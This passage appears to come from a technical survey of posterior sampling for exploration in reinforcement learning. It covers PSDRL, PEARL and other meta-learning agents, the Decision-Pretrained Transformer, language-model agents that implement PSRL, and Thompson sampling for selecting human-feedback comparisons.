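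Finding an optimal policy for every new model would take far too long, so the agent keeps training the same value network after each draw. Sasso and colleagues note that restarting the network would discard what the agent learned from transitions that have since left the buffer. But keeping it can hold the agent to its old policy, when a new draw is meant to let that policy change. As a compromise, they keep the network and add a one-step look-ahead, which uses the new model in every decision. In their tests, restarting the network worked worse even with about 60 percent more computation.

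"Posterior Sampling for Deep Reinforcement Learning" compares PSDRL with three other agents on 55 Atari games, with a million steps per game and three runs each. One of them, DreamerV2, also learns a latent model but does not sample from a posterior. Another, Successor Uncertainties, applies Bayesian linear regression to learned features of the value function. In the scores below, 0 percent corresponds to random play and 100 percent to a professional player.

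| | PSDRL | DreamerV2 | Ensemble with random priors | Successor Uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | 23% | 18% | 7% | 0% |
| Mean score | 58% | 100% | 0% | 21% |
| Hours per million steps | 8.5 | 11.1 | 8.9 | 5.7 |

PSDRL beat the ensemble in 48 games and lost in six. It beat DreamerV2 in 29 games and lost in 24. DreamerV2 has a higher mean because of very large scores in a few games. The mean for Successor Uncertainties comes almost entirely from one game, Berzerk.

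Part of PSDRL's lead over the ensemble probably comes from simply having a model, as in Strens's experiments on Chain. Sasso and colleagues therefore ran PSDRL with epsilon-greedy exploration instead of sampling. In Freeway, where rewards are rare, the sampling agent quickly learned the optimal policy. The epsilon-greedy agent took much longer when it reduced its random actions slowly, and settled on a worse policy when it reduced them quickly. This comparison is better evidence for posterior sampling than the main table, although it covers only a few games.

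PSDRL scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge and Venture. Sasso and colleagues say games like these would need a larger buffer, less frequent draws and longer planning. The method also assumes the environment is deterministic, so it would need to be changed to model customers who take the camera only half the time.

### Recent comparisons

The 2026 paper that tested BDQN also compared several posteriors on a regression problem with 300 noisy points on a ring with an empty centre. Each method produced ten networks, and the score measured how much they disagreed relative to the noise, with 0 meaning full agreement. Networks from a good posterior should agree on the ring and disagree in the centre.

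| Method | Disagreement in the hole | Disagreement on the ring | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented data (the method behind DP-DQN) | 1.41 | 0.18 | 5.9 s |
| Ensemble with random priors | 0.54 | 0.14 | 5.4 s |
| Dropout | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.7 s |
| Plain ensemble | 0.29 | 0.06 | 6.9 s |
| Variational inference | 0.07 | 0.09 | 2.1 s |

The variational networks disagreed slightly less where they had no data than where they had plenty. The top method's lead means less than it seems, because its prior places invented points in the region without data with a standard deviation of 1.5, compared with 0.3 for the noise. A user could also widen the ensemble's disagreement by scaling up its random priors.

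DP-DQN has the best recent results on Deep Sea. It solved grids with N = 50 in 1,925 episodes on average, and its learning time grew roughly as N^1.45, compared with N³ for the ensemble with random priors. A further experiment shows that success on Deep Sea depends at least as much on an optimistic prior as on an accurate posterior. With invented rewards that averaged zero instead of 0.5, the agent never found the treasure at N = 20. When each invented reward was the highest of ten zero-mean draws, it succeeded in every run, after 612 episodes on average.

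*PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2026) guides exploration with draws from a distribution over the weights of a continuous-control policy, rather than over values. The paper chooses this distribution to improve a guaranteed bound on performance instead of deriving it from Bayes' rule, so "posterior" here only means that it depends on the data. The agent performed about as well as leading methods, with a usable guarantee on its performance.

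No single method performs best on every benchmark. Adam LMCDQN did best on the long chains, but its comparison did not include random priors or DP-DQN. PSDRL did best among the posterior-sampling agents on Atari with a million steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, the leading methods do not use posterior sampling.

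## Inferring the task in meta-learning

An agent that learns each environment from scratch needs a prior over everything it could be wrong about, which in a deep network means every weight. Much of that uncertainty is unnecessary if the agent has already trained on similar environments. Suppose the online shop opens branches in many towns, with the same products and website but customers whose tastes differ. After a hundred towns, the agent has learned how the cart works and how much towns tend to differ. In the next town, it only has to infer the local tastes, which a few numbers may be enough to describe.

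In meta-learning, an agent trains on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Each task is an MDP drawn from the same distribution. The tasks share their states and actions but differ in their rewards or transition probabilities. The distribution of tasks is the natural prior for the next one. PSRL's regret guarantee averages over a prior that someone has to choose, but here the prior describes a real population of tasks, and the agent can learn it from examples.

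Zhou and colleagues learned such a prior for Q-functions built from known features. If the features are also unknown, a neural network can learn them together with a short description of each task.

### From transitions to a posterior over tasks

*Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou et al., 2019) introduced PEARL, an agent that describes each task with a short list of numbers, z. The numbers have no predefined meaning. The policy takes both the state and z as input, so a different z produces different behaviour. A second network, the encoder, estimates z from the agent's experience.

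In a new task, the agent works as follows:

1. Draw z from the prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 for each number.
2. Act on the state and this z until the episode ends.
3. Pass every transition seen so far in the task through the encoder, which turns each one into a normal distribution over z.
4. Multiply these distributions together to get the posterior, draw a new z from it, and start the next episode.

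PEARL has the same structure as PSRL, with z in place of the sampled MDP. It doesn't need to plan after sampling z, because the policy learned during training what to do for each z. In the new task, the network weights stay fixed and only the distribution over z changes. With a hypermodel, the agent instead learns by changing the weights, while the distribution of the random index stays fixed.

The multiplication in step 4 is simple for normal distributions. Suppose z is a single number and the agent has seen two transitions. The encoder turns one into N(1, 1), a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, and the other into N(3, 1). The product of their densities is proportional to

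exp(−(z − 1)²/2) · exp(−(z − 3)²/2) = exp(−(z − 2)² − 1)

which is the shape of N(2, 1/2). In general, the inverse variances add up, and the new mean is the average of the old means weighted by their inverse variances. A transition that reveals little about the task should therefore get a large variance, so that it hardly moves the result.

PEARL leaves the prior N(0, 1) out of this product and uses it only for the first draw and during training. If the factors were likelihoods, Bayes' rule would include the prior and give N(4/3, 1/3) instead. The variance of the product also does not depend on how well the transitions agree. The factors N(−7, 1) and N(11, 1) would also give N(2, 1/2), although two such different readings ought to make the agent less certain.

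A product does not depend on the order of its factors, so the encoder ignores the order of the transitions. Rakelly and colleagues justify this with the Markov property, because in an MDP the order adds no information about the task. For the same reason, PSRL's posterior uses only counts and ignores order. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Soufi Enavati, Honari and Najjaran, 2025) points out that ignoring order limits the method when the agent sees only part of the state or when events far apart in time are connected.

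### Training the encoder and the policy

PEARL builds on soft actor-critic, a method for continuous actions such as the forces on a robot's joints. One network, the critic, estimates Q-values, and another, the actor, chooses the actions. Both receive z. The critic minimizes the average of

(Q(s, a, z) − r − V(s′, z))²

where V comes from a target network. The same z appears on both sides, so each z has its own consistent value function, much as each head in bootstrapped DQN learns from its own targets. The actor's training moves its action probabilities towards being proportional to exp(Q(s, a, z)), which is Boltzmann exploration with a temperature of 1.

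The encoder has no correct answers to learn from. Rakelly and colleagues train it to reduce the critic's error, plus a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its output and the prior. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. For a single number with mean μ and variance σ², it is

½ · (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The penalty is zero if the encoder returns the prior, and about 2.1β if it returns N(2, 1/2). Moving away from the prior therefore lowers the total loss only if it reduces the critic's error by more than the penalty. This constraint, called an information bottleneck, makes the encoder less likely to store details of the training tasks that don't affect their values and so wouldn't help in a new task.

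Rakelly and colleagues also tried training the encoder to maximize the actor's return or to reconstruct states and rewards, but training it through the critic worked best.

The choice of training data turned out to matter a lot. Soft actor-critic can learn from old transitions, so it needs much less data. But a meta-learner should train under the conditions it will face later, and in a new task the encoder will receive only what the current policy has just collected. PEARL therefore samples separately for the two parts. The actor and critic train on transitions from the whole replay buffer, treating z as part of the state. The encoder trains on transitions from the most recent batch of experience, and the agent collects a new batch every 1,000 training steps.

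### Six robot benchmarks and a hidden goal

Rakelly and colleagues tested PEARL on six families of simulated robot tasks, with episodes of 200 steps and three runs per method.

| Robot | What differs between tasks | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | forward or backward | 2 in all | – |
| Half-cheetah | target speed | 100 | 30 |
| Humanoid | direction | 100 | 30 |
| Ant | forward or backward | 2 in all | – |
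| Ant | goal position | 100 | 30 |
| Walker | physical properties of the robot | 40 | 10 |

The competing methods were MAML and ProMP, which adapt by gradient steps, and RL², which uses a recurrent network with a memory of earlier episodes. PEARL needed 20 to 100 times less training data than these methods, and its final performance was 50 to 100 percent higher in five of the six families.

Most of PEARL's saving in data probably comes from reusing old transitions rather than from posterior sampling, since the other methods learn only from fresh data. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) also considers this the most likely reason for PEARL's lead. Some of the benchmarks are easy, too. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (Ben-Iwhiwhu, Dick and colleagues, 2021) notes that the half-cheetah benchmarks have either only two tasks or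 a small range of speeds. An agent that has trained on running both forward and backward never meets a new task.

A navigation problem gives better evidence about exploration. A point robot has to find a goal somewhere on the edge of a semicircle and gets a reward only when it is close. Rakelly and colleagues trained PEARL on 100 goals and tested it on 100 others, with a reward radius of 0.2 or 0.8. PEARL began to adapt after five episodes on average. When they replaced the distribution over z with a single best estimate, the agent could explore only by dithering, through randomness in its individual actions, and it could not solve the task.

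The experiment shows that a learned prior can guide exploration where rewards are rare, but during training the agent received a reward at every step based on its distance from the goal. Without that reward, it would have had to solve many hard exploration problems from scratch to learn the prior.

Rakelly and colleagues also tested their design choices on the half-cheetah with different target speeds:

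- A recurrent encoder that read transitions in order did about as well as the product of normal distributions but trained more slowly.
- If the actor and critic also trained on whole trajectories instead of separate transitions, performance dropped steeply.
- Drawing the encoder's data from the whole replay buffer hurt performance significantly. Giving the encoder the same old batch as the actor and critic reduced the damage, perhaps because the correlation made learning easier.

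### MAESN: exploring from the prior, adapting by gradient

A year before PEARL, Gupta, Mendonca and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning of Structured Exploration Strategies*, trained a policy that takes a random z and keeps it for a whole episode. Their method, MAESN, has no encoder. In a new task, it starts with the same unit normal prior and then adjusts the mean and variance of z by policy gradient, making draws that earned a high reward more likely.

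During training, each task has its own mean and variance. Gupta and colleagues maximize the reward the agent earns after one gradient step on these parameters, with a KL penalty for moving away from the prior. Since the reward before the step doesn't count, the distributions for the training tasks can stay close to the prior until the agent adapts. This makes the prior a suitable starting point for an unseen task.

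Gupta and colleagues used three families of 100 training tasks each: pushing one of several blocks to a target without knowing which block matters, driving a wheeled robot to a hidden goal, and walking a four-legged robot to a hidden goal. As in the PEARL experiment, rewards were frequent in training and rare in testing. MAESN learned faster than MAML, RL² and agents that started from scratch, and reached higher rewards. In block pushing, an agent that started from scratch nearly matched MAESN by the end, but on the four-legged robot only MAESN adapted effectively. The robot's walks covered a much wider area when z varied between episodes than when they held z fixed, so the agent was using z to explore.

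The policy gradient multiplies each draw's contribution by the reward it earned. If an episode earns nothing, the update is zero, and the next z comes from the same distribution. A posterior can change even after a failure, because finding no goal in one place makes the other places more likely. If a goal is equally likely to be in any of ten places, an agent that keeps drawing from the prior needs ten episodes on average to find it, while one that rules out the places it has tried needs 5.5.

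In the semicircle task, PEARL found the goals in fewer episodes than MAESN and performed better at the end, after about 1 million training steps compared with MAESN's 100 million. This doesn't prove that PEARL's encoder learned to rule places out, because some of the advantage may come after the first success, when the encoder can change z in one step while MAESN has to follow a gradient.

### Is the distribution over z really a posterior?

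PSRL's guarantees require the agent's draws to have the same distribution as the true environment, given the data. PEARL's training does not ensure this. Suppose the shop's data so far fit two kinds of town equally well, and suggesting a camera is worth 0 in one and 4 in the other. A correct posterior for this value has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. If the critic's estimate is simply z, the encoder minimizes

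(μ − 2)² + 4 + σ² + β · ½ · (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The 4 is the agent's real uncertainty about the town, but it does not affect the best σ², which is β/(2 + β). For β = 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.22, the same as if the agent knew the town perfectly. Variational agents that draw a value and its target independently become overconfident for the same reason.

A real critic is more flexible than this and can learn to respond to small differences in z. The example therefore shows that β, which the researcher tunes, can determine the spread of PEARL's draws, but not that the draws are always too narrow. The navigation ablation shows only that some randomness in z is better than none, which is a much weaker property than calibration.

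Soufi Enavati and colleagues object to training the encoder through the control objective. They argue that z then reflects what helps the current policy rather than the structure of the task, and that noisy learning signals make the encoder unstable. Their encoder, CRAFT, learns only by predicting rewards and next states, as does the one in VariBAD, a method that aims at the Bayes-optimal policy. CRAFT doesn't take the agent's actions as input, so that its belief depends less on how the agent behaves. On ten types of robot-arm task, it adapted faster than the methods they compared it with. But Rakelly and colleagues had found that training the encoder by prediction worked worse in PEARL, so the better training signal may depend on the rest of the agent.

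The shape of the distribution is also a problem. Suppose z encodes the position of the goal on the semicircle, and the agent has searched the middle without success. The goal is now probably on the far left or the far right. A single normal distribution can't have two peaks, so it must either favour one side or keep sending the agent back to the middle. *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Flow-Based Task Inference* (2026) raises the same objection for agents that learn from stored data, which several policies may have collected. Its method passes a sample from a normal distribution through a chain of invertible functions, which can produce distributions with more complicated shapes.

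These errors matter because the policy's only information about the task is z. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the error in a policy's value, with a separate term for errors in z. This term is small if z predicts rewards and transitions almost as well as the true identity of the task would. The bound assumes that the encoder achieves this.

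### When the encoder is wrong

The encoder estimates z in a single pass, and no error signal corrects the estimate if it is wrong. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scouting the Dynamics Gap*, consider this the main weakness of PEARL-style inference. Their robot-arm method, SCOUT, adds a model that predicts the outcome of each action from z. After an attempt, the robot adjusts z by gradient descent until the model's prediction matches what happened. The policy uses the same z, so its next action changes too. If a bar tips to the left when lifted, for instance, the updated z changes where the robot grips it next time.

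Li and colleagues compared several ways of adapting on five tasks with a hidden property, such as the friction of a brick or the balance point of a bar. All four methods in the table learned from examples of correct actions, so the comparison tested only how PEARL infers the task, not the full reinforcement learning agent. Each score is the average number of attempts until success over 400 trials.

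| | No adaptation | PEARL-style | Policy that reads past attempts | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide a brick | 6.39 | 5.03 | 3.92 | 3.37 |
| Push a bar | 7.95 | 4.51 | 4.65 | 4.14 |
| Pick up a bar | 4.96 | 4.89 | 3.36 | 2.83 |
| Open a box | 2.41 | 2.24 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| Turn a faucet | 2.22 | 1.54 | 1.61 | 1.54 |

PEARL-style inference helped a lot with pushing the bar but hardly at all with picking it up. It did as well as SCOUT on the faucet, which has only two options. A policy that took the past attempts as input, without a distribution over z, did better overall. Every failed attempt in these tasks reveals a lot about the hidden property, so using that evidence well probably matters more than exploring coherently.

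### Tasks outside the training distribution

A learned prior also limits which goals the agent can explore. If every training goal lies on the upper semicircle, a goal on the lower one is outside the distribution of training tasks. The agent can keep sampling values of z, but the policy has only learned to turn them into trips to the upper half. More data will not help as long as the weights stay fixed. A random prior function contains no knowledge of where goals are likely to be, but it doesn't rule out the lower half either.

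One argument Gupta and colleagues give for adapting by gradient is that if an unfamiliar task makes the learned starting point useless, an agent trained with MAML can still improve slowly through ordinary policy gradient. The argument applies less well to their own method, MAESN, because the version they preferred adjusts only the distribution over z and leaves the policy's weights unchanged.

Slow improvement is also not much use when the agent has only a few episodes. Hoppmann and Scholz report that for half-cheetah speeds outside the training range, MAML scored no better than −400, while RL² reached about −150 almost from the start (scores closer to zero are better). RL² does not change its weights in a new task, so fixed weights are not always a handicap when the task is only slightly unfamiliar.

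Performance can drop even on values that fall in gaps within the training range. Li and colleagues divided the range of each hidden property into five segments, trained SCOUT on the first, third and fifth, and tested it on the other two. This was a mild test, because both new segments lay between familiar ones. For picking up a bar, the average number of attempts rose from 2.25 on familiar segments to 4.56 on the new ones, only slightly better than the 4.96 of a policy that had trained on the whole range but did not adapt. For sliding a brick, the average rose only from 3.14 to 3.36.

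Some families contain tasks that differ in kind, such as opening a drawer and pressing a button, with no in-between tasks connecting them. According to Soufi Enavati and colleagues, methods based on PEARL handle changes in a goal or a speed well but struggle with differences like these. Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the policy, because a single standard network has to produce very different behaviour for each z. They added units that can switch other units on or off or reverse their sign. In PEARL and in a gradient-based method, this made little difference on simple tasks but helped more as the tasks became more complex.

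### Waiting for the episode to end

PEARL keeps the z it sampled until the episode ends, even if the first few steps show that it was wrong. In the half-cheetah task, where the agent has to run either forward or backward, the first rewards reveal the right direction, but an agent that sampled the wrong one keeps running the wrong way for the rest of its 200 steps. Sampling again at every step would lose the coherent exploration that let the agent find the goals on the semicircle.

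The main benchmark results do not show this delay, because Rakelly and colleagues measured final performance only after the agent had two episodes of data. Hoppmann and Scholz conclude from later comparisons that PEARL always needs those two episodes before it performs well. On Meta-World, a harder set of robot-arm tasks, it did not solve any task until the third episode. VariBAD updates its belief after every step and adapts within the first episode on tasks with the half-cheetah and similar robots. On some tasks it earned three times as much reward as PEARL, although PEARL needed much less training data.

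PEARL is still a common point of comparison, for example in *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Hoppmann and Scholz recommend methods like PEARL where data are scarce, as in medicine, where each patient provides only a few observations. For self-driving cars, which must perform well from the first attempt, they consider VariBAD and large transformer-based agents more promising.

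## Posterior sampling in sequence models and language agents

PEARL uses one network to infer z and another to act on it. A single network that learns to predict the best action from past interactions can replace both, without using z. Drawing an action from its output amounts to Thompson sampling.

### Predicting the best action

Suppose an agent has pulled each of two arms once, and only the first paid off. With uniform priors, the first arm is the better one with probability 5/6. Now suppose a researcher simulates millions of bandits with random success rates, records a few pulls from each, and trains a network to name the better arm. Among the simulated bandits with this same record, the first arm is better in five cases out of six. If the network gives it a probability of p, the average training loss on these cases is

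−(5/6) · ln p − (1/6) · ln(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = 5/6. The network never computes a Beta distribution and only learns to match a frequency. But an agent that draws its next pull from the network's output chooses each arm with the posterior probability that it is the best, which is Thompson's rule.

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, built the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) on this idea. A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. They train theirs as follows:

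1. Draw a task from a distribution of training tasks.
2. Collect some interactions with it, for example by acting at random.
3. Pick a state and find the optimal action there.
4. Train the transformer to predict that action from the state and the interactions.

In a new task, the transformer's weights stay fixed and the record of interactions starts empty. The agent samples each action from the transformer's output and adds each finished episode to the record.

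Lee and colleagues first trained DPT on bandits with five arms. On 200 new bandits, its regret over 500 pulls was about as low as that of Thompson sampling and UCB, although nothing in its training rewarded exploration. In another test, the rewards of ten arms depended on two hidden features, and the training interactions came from a Thompson sampling agent that did not use them. DPT had much lower regret than that agent and nearly matched an optimistic algorithm that was given the features. It could outperform the agent because it was trained to predict the best arm rather than the agent's choices.

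DPT was also tested in Dark Room, a 10-by-10 grid where the agent earns 1 for every step it spends at a hidden goal. It was trained on 80 of the 100 possible goals and tested on the other 20. Given a record of random moves that had earned 1.1 on average, it earned 61.5 in 100 steps. When it had to explore from scratch, it ended with a higher return than RL².

Training requires a label giving the optimal action for every example, so someone has to solve the training tasks first. In Dark Room, labels from agents trained with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, worked about as well as optimal ones.

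### When the match with PSRL is exact

Lee and colleagues proved that DPT behaves exactly like PSRL under three conditions, one of which is that the transformer has learned the training distribution perfectly. Its prior is then the distribution of training tasks. If no task is more than C times as likely at test time as it was in training, the regret bound is C times the 2013 bound for PSRL. The 20 test goals in Dark Room never occurred in training, so no finite C covers them, and DPT's success there depended on the network's ability to generalize.

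Tasks with several steps add a condition about the current episode. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be at the left or right end of a corridor, and the agent starts in the middle. If the agent draws each action separately, it is equally likely to go left or right at each step, so it wanders around the middle, as PSRL would if it sampled a new model at every step.

The remedy is to show the transformer the states and actions of the current episode so far, and to train it on examples in which all those actions were optimal. If the agent first steps left, the transformer then predicts actions as if the reward were on the left, and the agent keeps going left. Choosing the first action at random thus serves as sampling a hypothesis, which the later actions follow.

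The proof covers this version, but the experiments used a simpler approximation that ignores the current episode. The bandit results still test the theorem, because a bandit episode lasts one step. The Dark Room results only show that the approximation works well in that environment.

The remaining condition is that whoever chose the actions in the training examples must not have known more about the task than the record contains. This condition guards against a subtle error that any predictor can make once it starts to act.

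### Why an agent's own actions are not evidence

Suppose one of two arms gives a reward with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. A sequence model has trained on recordings of experts who knew which arm was better and pulled it 90 percent of the time. If its input shows an expert pulling arm 1, the model should raise the odds that arm 1 is better from 1:1 to 9:1.

Now the model plays by predicting what an expert would do next. It has no data yet and happens to pull arm 1. If it treats this pull as an expert's, it arrives at the same odds of 9:1 in favor of arm 1, although it has learned nothing. If the pull then fails, the failure multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.6, lowering them to 6:1. After a second failed pull of arm 1, they are 36:1, so the model has grown more confident in an arm that failed both times. If it had updated only on the failures, its odds in favor of arm 1 would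 have fallen to 2:3 and then 4:9.

Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, proposed the Bayesian control rule to prevent this. The rule treats the agent's actions as interventions, which carry no information about the task, and treats only their results as observations. Ortega's web page *Thompson Sampling & Bayesian Control Rule* illustrates this with a barometer, which predicts good weather when it rises, unless someone has pushed it up by hand.

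For a bandit with unknown success rates θ, the rule gives

P(θ | actions, rewards) ∝ P(θ) · Π P(reward | θ, action)

Ordinary conditioning would also multiply by P(action | θ) for every past action, and this factor caused the false confidence in the example. Without it, the posterior is the usual product of Beta distributions, and drawing the next optimal action from the model is Thompson sampling. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Controller for Undiscounted Markov Decision Processes* (2010) applies the same rule to MDPs and derives an algorithm close to Bayesian Q-learning.

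*Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls the error a delusion and warns that it can affect large sequence models used for control. The error arises when something hidden, such as the experts' knowledge of the better arm, influences both the actions and the observations. If nothing is hidden, conditioning on past actions does no harm.

This explains the condition on DPT's training interactions. If the recorded actions depended only on what the record contains, their probability is the same under every hypothesis and cancels out. DPT would then learn the same behaviour from random interactions as from those of a Thompson sampling agent, provided both could produce the same records. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) includes DPT as a special case of a more general theory, in which DPT's learning target also doesn't depend on how the interactions were collected. When Lee and colleagues deliberately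 mixed expert actions into the record, DPT learned to favour actions that appeared often. That helped it learn from recorded expert data, but could lead an agent exploring on its own to rely on its early guesses.

In the corridor, the agent treats its own step to the left as evidence that the reward is on the left. This is harmless because it lasts only until the episode ends. The episode then becomes part of the record, where the choice of action no longer counts as evidence.

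### PSRL made of language-model calls

DPT depends on training tasks that someone has already solved. A large language model already has broad knowledge that could serve as a prior, but it may not explore well if it simply reads its past attempts and picks an action. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, therefore assigned the parts of PSRL to separate calls:

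1. At the start of an episode, one call reads a written summary of what the agent knows and doesn't know, and writes down one specific hypothesis.
2. At every step, a second call chooses the best action as if that hypothesis were true.
3. After the episode, a third call revises the summary in light of what happened.

None of the prompts includes an instruction to explore. The designer writes the prior in ordinary language and can limit it to what matters for the task. In the word game Wordle, for example, the agent only has to track which target words are possible, since the target determines all transitions and rewards.

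In one task, the agent had eight attempts to open a lock with a code of three different digits. After each digit, it learned whether the digit was in the right place, belonged elsewhere, or was not in the code. Suppose it tries 1-2-3 and learns that 1 is correct, 2 belongs elsewhere, and 3 is absent. The 2 must come last and seven digits could go in the middle, so seven of the 720 possible codes remain. The agent then draws one of them and tries it.

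On this lock and in Wordle, the PSRL agent had lower regret than three other agents when all used GPT-4o. One of them, Reflexion, writes itself advice after every attempt. Its early advice was mostly to try untested digits or letters, with no plan for how to do so. DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, improved every agent in Wordle, but the best of the other agents with DeepSeek-R1 was not significantly better than the PSRL agent with GPT-4o.

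In a customer-service task, the agent's performance depended heavily on its prior. The agent had 20 turns to resolve a simulated customer's problem, starting from a list of possible causes written by GPT-4o. The list sometimes omitted the real cause, and the agent could not add it, but it still did about as well as the baselines. When Arumugam and Griffiths ensured that the list included the real cause, the agent did far better than the baselines. That comparison favors the agent, because a real help desk could not guarantee that the real cause would be on the list.

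Random transitions were much harder for the agent. On a three-state version of RiverSwim, the agent with GPT-4o had nearly linear regret. With o1-mini, an early reasoning model, it did about as well as ordinary PSRL, at a cost of $7.50 per run of 35 episodes. Adding a fourth state brought back linear regret. The call that selected actions often chose ones that led to the small reward downstream, even when the sampled model was accurate. With GPT-4o, the call that revised the summary occasionally omitted a transition, which stopped all progress if the route upstream depended on it.

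GPT-4o and o1-mini are far weaker than current models, so the four-state failure is probably not a lasting limit. A simpler fix in RiverSwim would be to have a short program keep the counts and solve the sampled model exactly, leaving the language model to the parts that need language. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) argues for building agents from known algorithms, with either a language model or a software tool filling each role.

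### Is a written summary a posterior?

Arumugam and Griffiths call the summary a posterior for convenience but acknowledge that it is not an actual posterior distribution. How close it comes depends on the task. For the lock, GPT-4o tended to list every code that was still possible. If the list is complete and every code on it is equally likely, it fully specifies the true posterior. Wordle had too many possible words to list, so the model noted the letters and positions it had established, which still rule out most words. In both games, the evidence eliminates hypotheses, which text can record well.

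RiverSwim instead requires probabilities that change gradually. The agent's written prior for each row of the four-state version was Dirichlet(0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). After ten identical transitions, the true posterior gives the other three states a combined average probability of 0.3/10.4, or about 3 percent. The language model recorded the correct visit counts in its summary but did not sample from the posterior they imply, and many of the models it wrote down still gave substantial probability to transitions that do not exist.

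A bandit experiment showed the same weakness. One arm gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4. The agent's behaviour depended heavily on the temperature of the sampling call, which controls how random the model's text is. At a temperature of 1 or below, the supposed draws usually favoured the arm with the most successes so far, so the agent was nearly greedy. At 1.2 it had lower regret than real Thompson sampling over 100 pulls, though in only 20 runs. A true posterior draw has no temperature to set, because the success and failure counts alone determine its spread. A temperature of 1.2 may not suit another task, or even the same task after more pulls.

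Nobody has shown that a language model's draws follow the true posterior, so PSRL's regret bounds do not carry over to these agents.

### Sampling a prompt for each attempt

A language model can also guide another model's exploration during training. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (Jiang, Marangola et al., July 2026) used this approach for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Adding random noise to the movements usually produces slight variations of the same failure, while changing the instruction can change the whole attempt. One simulated robot arm picked up a mug when told to close a microwave, but sometimes closed the microwave when told to "push on the microwave door until it shuts", with no change to the model's weights.

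The PDE method uses a vision-language model to review failed attempts and generate new wordings of the instruction. PDE keeps every wording that succeeds at least once in ten trials. During training, the robot uses one wording for a whole attempt, and reinforcement learning strengthens the behavior that succeeds. As the robot improves, it receives the original instruction more often, since that is what users will give it.

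Jiang and colleagues present PDE as parallel to PSRL, "without explicit Bayesian inference". Both methods draw once per episode and use that draw throughout. But PDE picks uniformly from the wordings it has kept, so a wording that worked once is as likely to be chosen as one that worked nine times. In the robot experiments, the set of wordings stayed fixed once training began. The wordings also serve only to vary the robot's behaviour and are not hypotheses about the environment.

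On three tasks with a real robot arm, PDE raised the average success rate from 15 to 45 percent after 128 practice attempts per task, while ordinary training with noisy actions reached 20 percent. Each figure comes from only 20 test attempts per task. The simulations suggest that finding good wordings mattered more than keeping one wording for a whole attempt. Random paraphrases, which were also kept for a whole attempt, gave little or no benefit over action noise. On one set of tasks, they succeeded in 6.8 percent of attempts before training, compared with 29.2 percent for the wordings PDE had found.

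Results for training language models themselves were weaker. On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, PDE learned faster at first, but the standard method finished ahead. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2026 mathematics contest, a small model improved slightly faster with PDE and ended at the same level. The model was trained and tested on the same AIME problems, so the test measured learning speed, not generalization.

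### Choosing which answers people compare

Exploration also matters when language models learn from human feedback. People usually compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. In standard practice, the language model generates both answers at random, regardless of how informative the comparison may be.

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, chose the pairs of answers by double Thompson sampling. Their reward model was an ensemble of ten small networks, a simple kind of epistemic neural network. For each prompt, the language model wrote 100 candidate answers. The agent drew one ensemble member at random and took the answer it scored highest. For the second answer, it kept drawing members until one gave a different answer the highest score. After 30 failed tries, it picked the second answer at random.

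Suppose seven ensemble members prefer answer A, two prefer B, and one prefers C. If there were no limit on tries, the agent would ask people to compare A with B 64 percent of the time, A with C 31 percent, and B with C 5 percent. It would not ask about the other 97 answers, which no member ranks first. An earlier method, in *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023), drew one model from an ensemble and had it write both answers.

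Double Thompson sampling matched what standard practice achieved with 30,000 comparisons while using about a tenth as many. It also beat Boltzmann exploration, the best of the tested methods that used a single reward estimate. A method that always chose the pair with the most uncertain outcome did very well at first but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept collecting information about answers already known to be poor.

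A larger reward model simulated the raters in these experiments, and it agreed with real human preferences about 75 percent of the time. A simulated rater can compare any two answers without effort. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that choosing queries only for their information can make them hard for people to answer. Two answers that could both be the best may be especially hard to tell apart, so the tenfold saving might be smaller with human raters.

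Dwaracherla and colleagues also left the language model's weights unchanged. They used the reward model only to pick the best of 100 answers. They judged each answer on its own, so each prompt was a bandit problem. In a longer conversation, a clarifying question might earn little approval at first but lead to a much better answer later. Finding such questions would require deep exploration, which they left to future work.

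## Why posterior sampling is not optimal exploration

A posterior-sampling agent chooses actions that would maximize reward if its sampled hypothesis were true, so it gains information only as a by-product. It would never ask a clarifying question just to learn from the answer. The Bayes-optimal policy also takes into account the value of what the agent will learn.

### Treating the belief as part of the state

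Suppose the online shop has an old product that 55 percent of customers buy and a new one with a uniform prior over its success rate. Each sale earns 1, and only two customers are left. Showing both of them the old product earns 1.10 on average. If the shop shows the new product first, it expects only 0.5 from that customer. However, a sale raises the new product's estimated success rate to 2/3, so the shop shows it again, and after a refusal the shop can return to the old product. The expected total is

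0.5 + ½ · 2/3 + ½ · 0.55 = 1.108

so trying the new product is slightly better. With only one customer left it would be worse, because the shop could no longer use what it learned.

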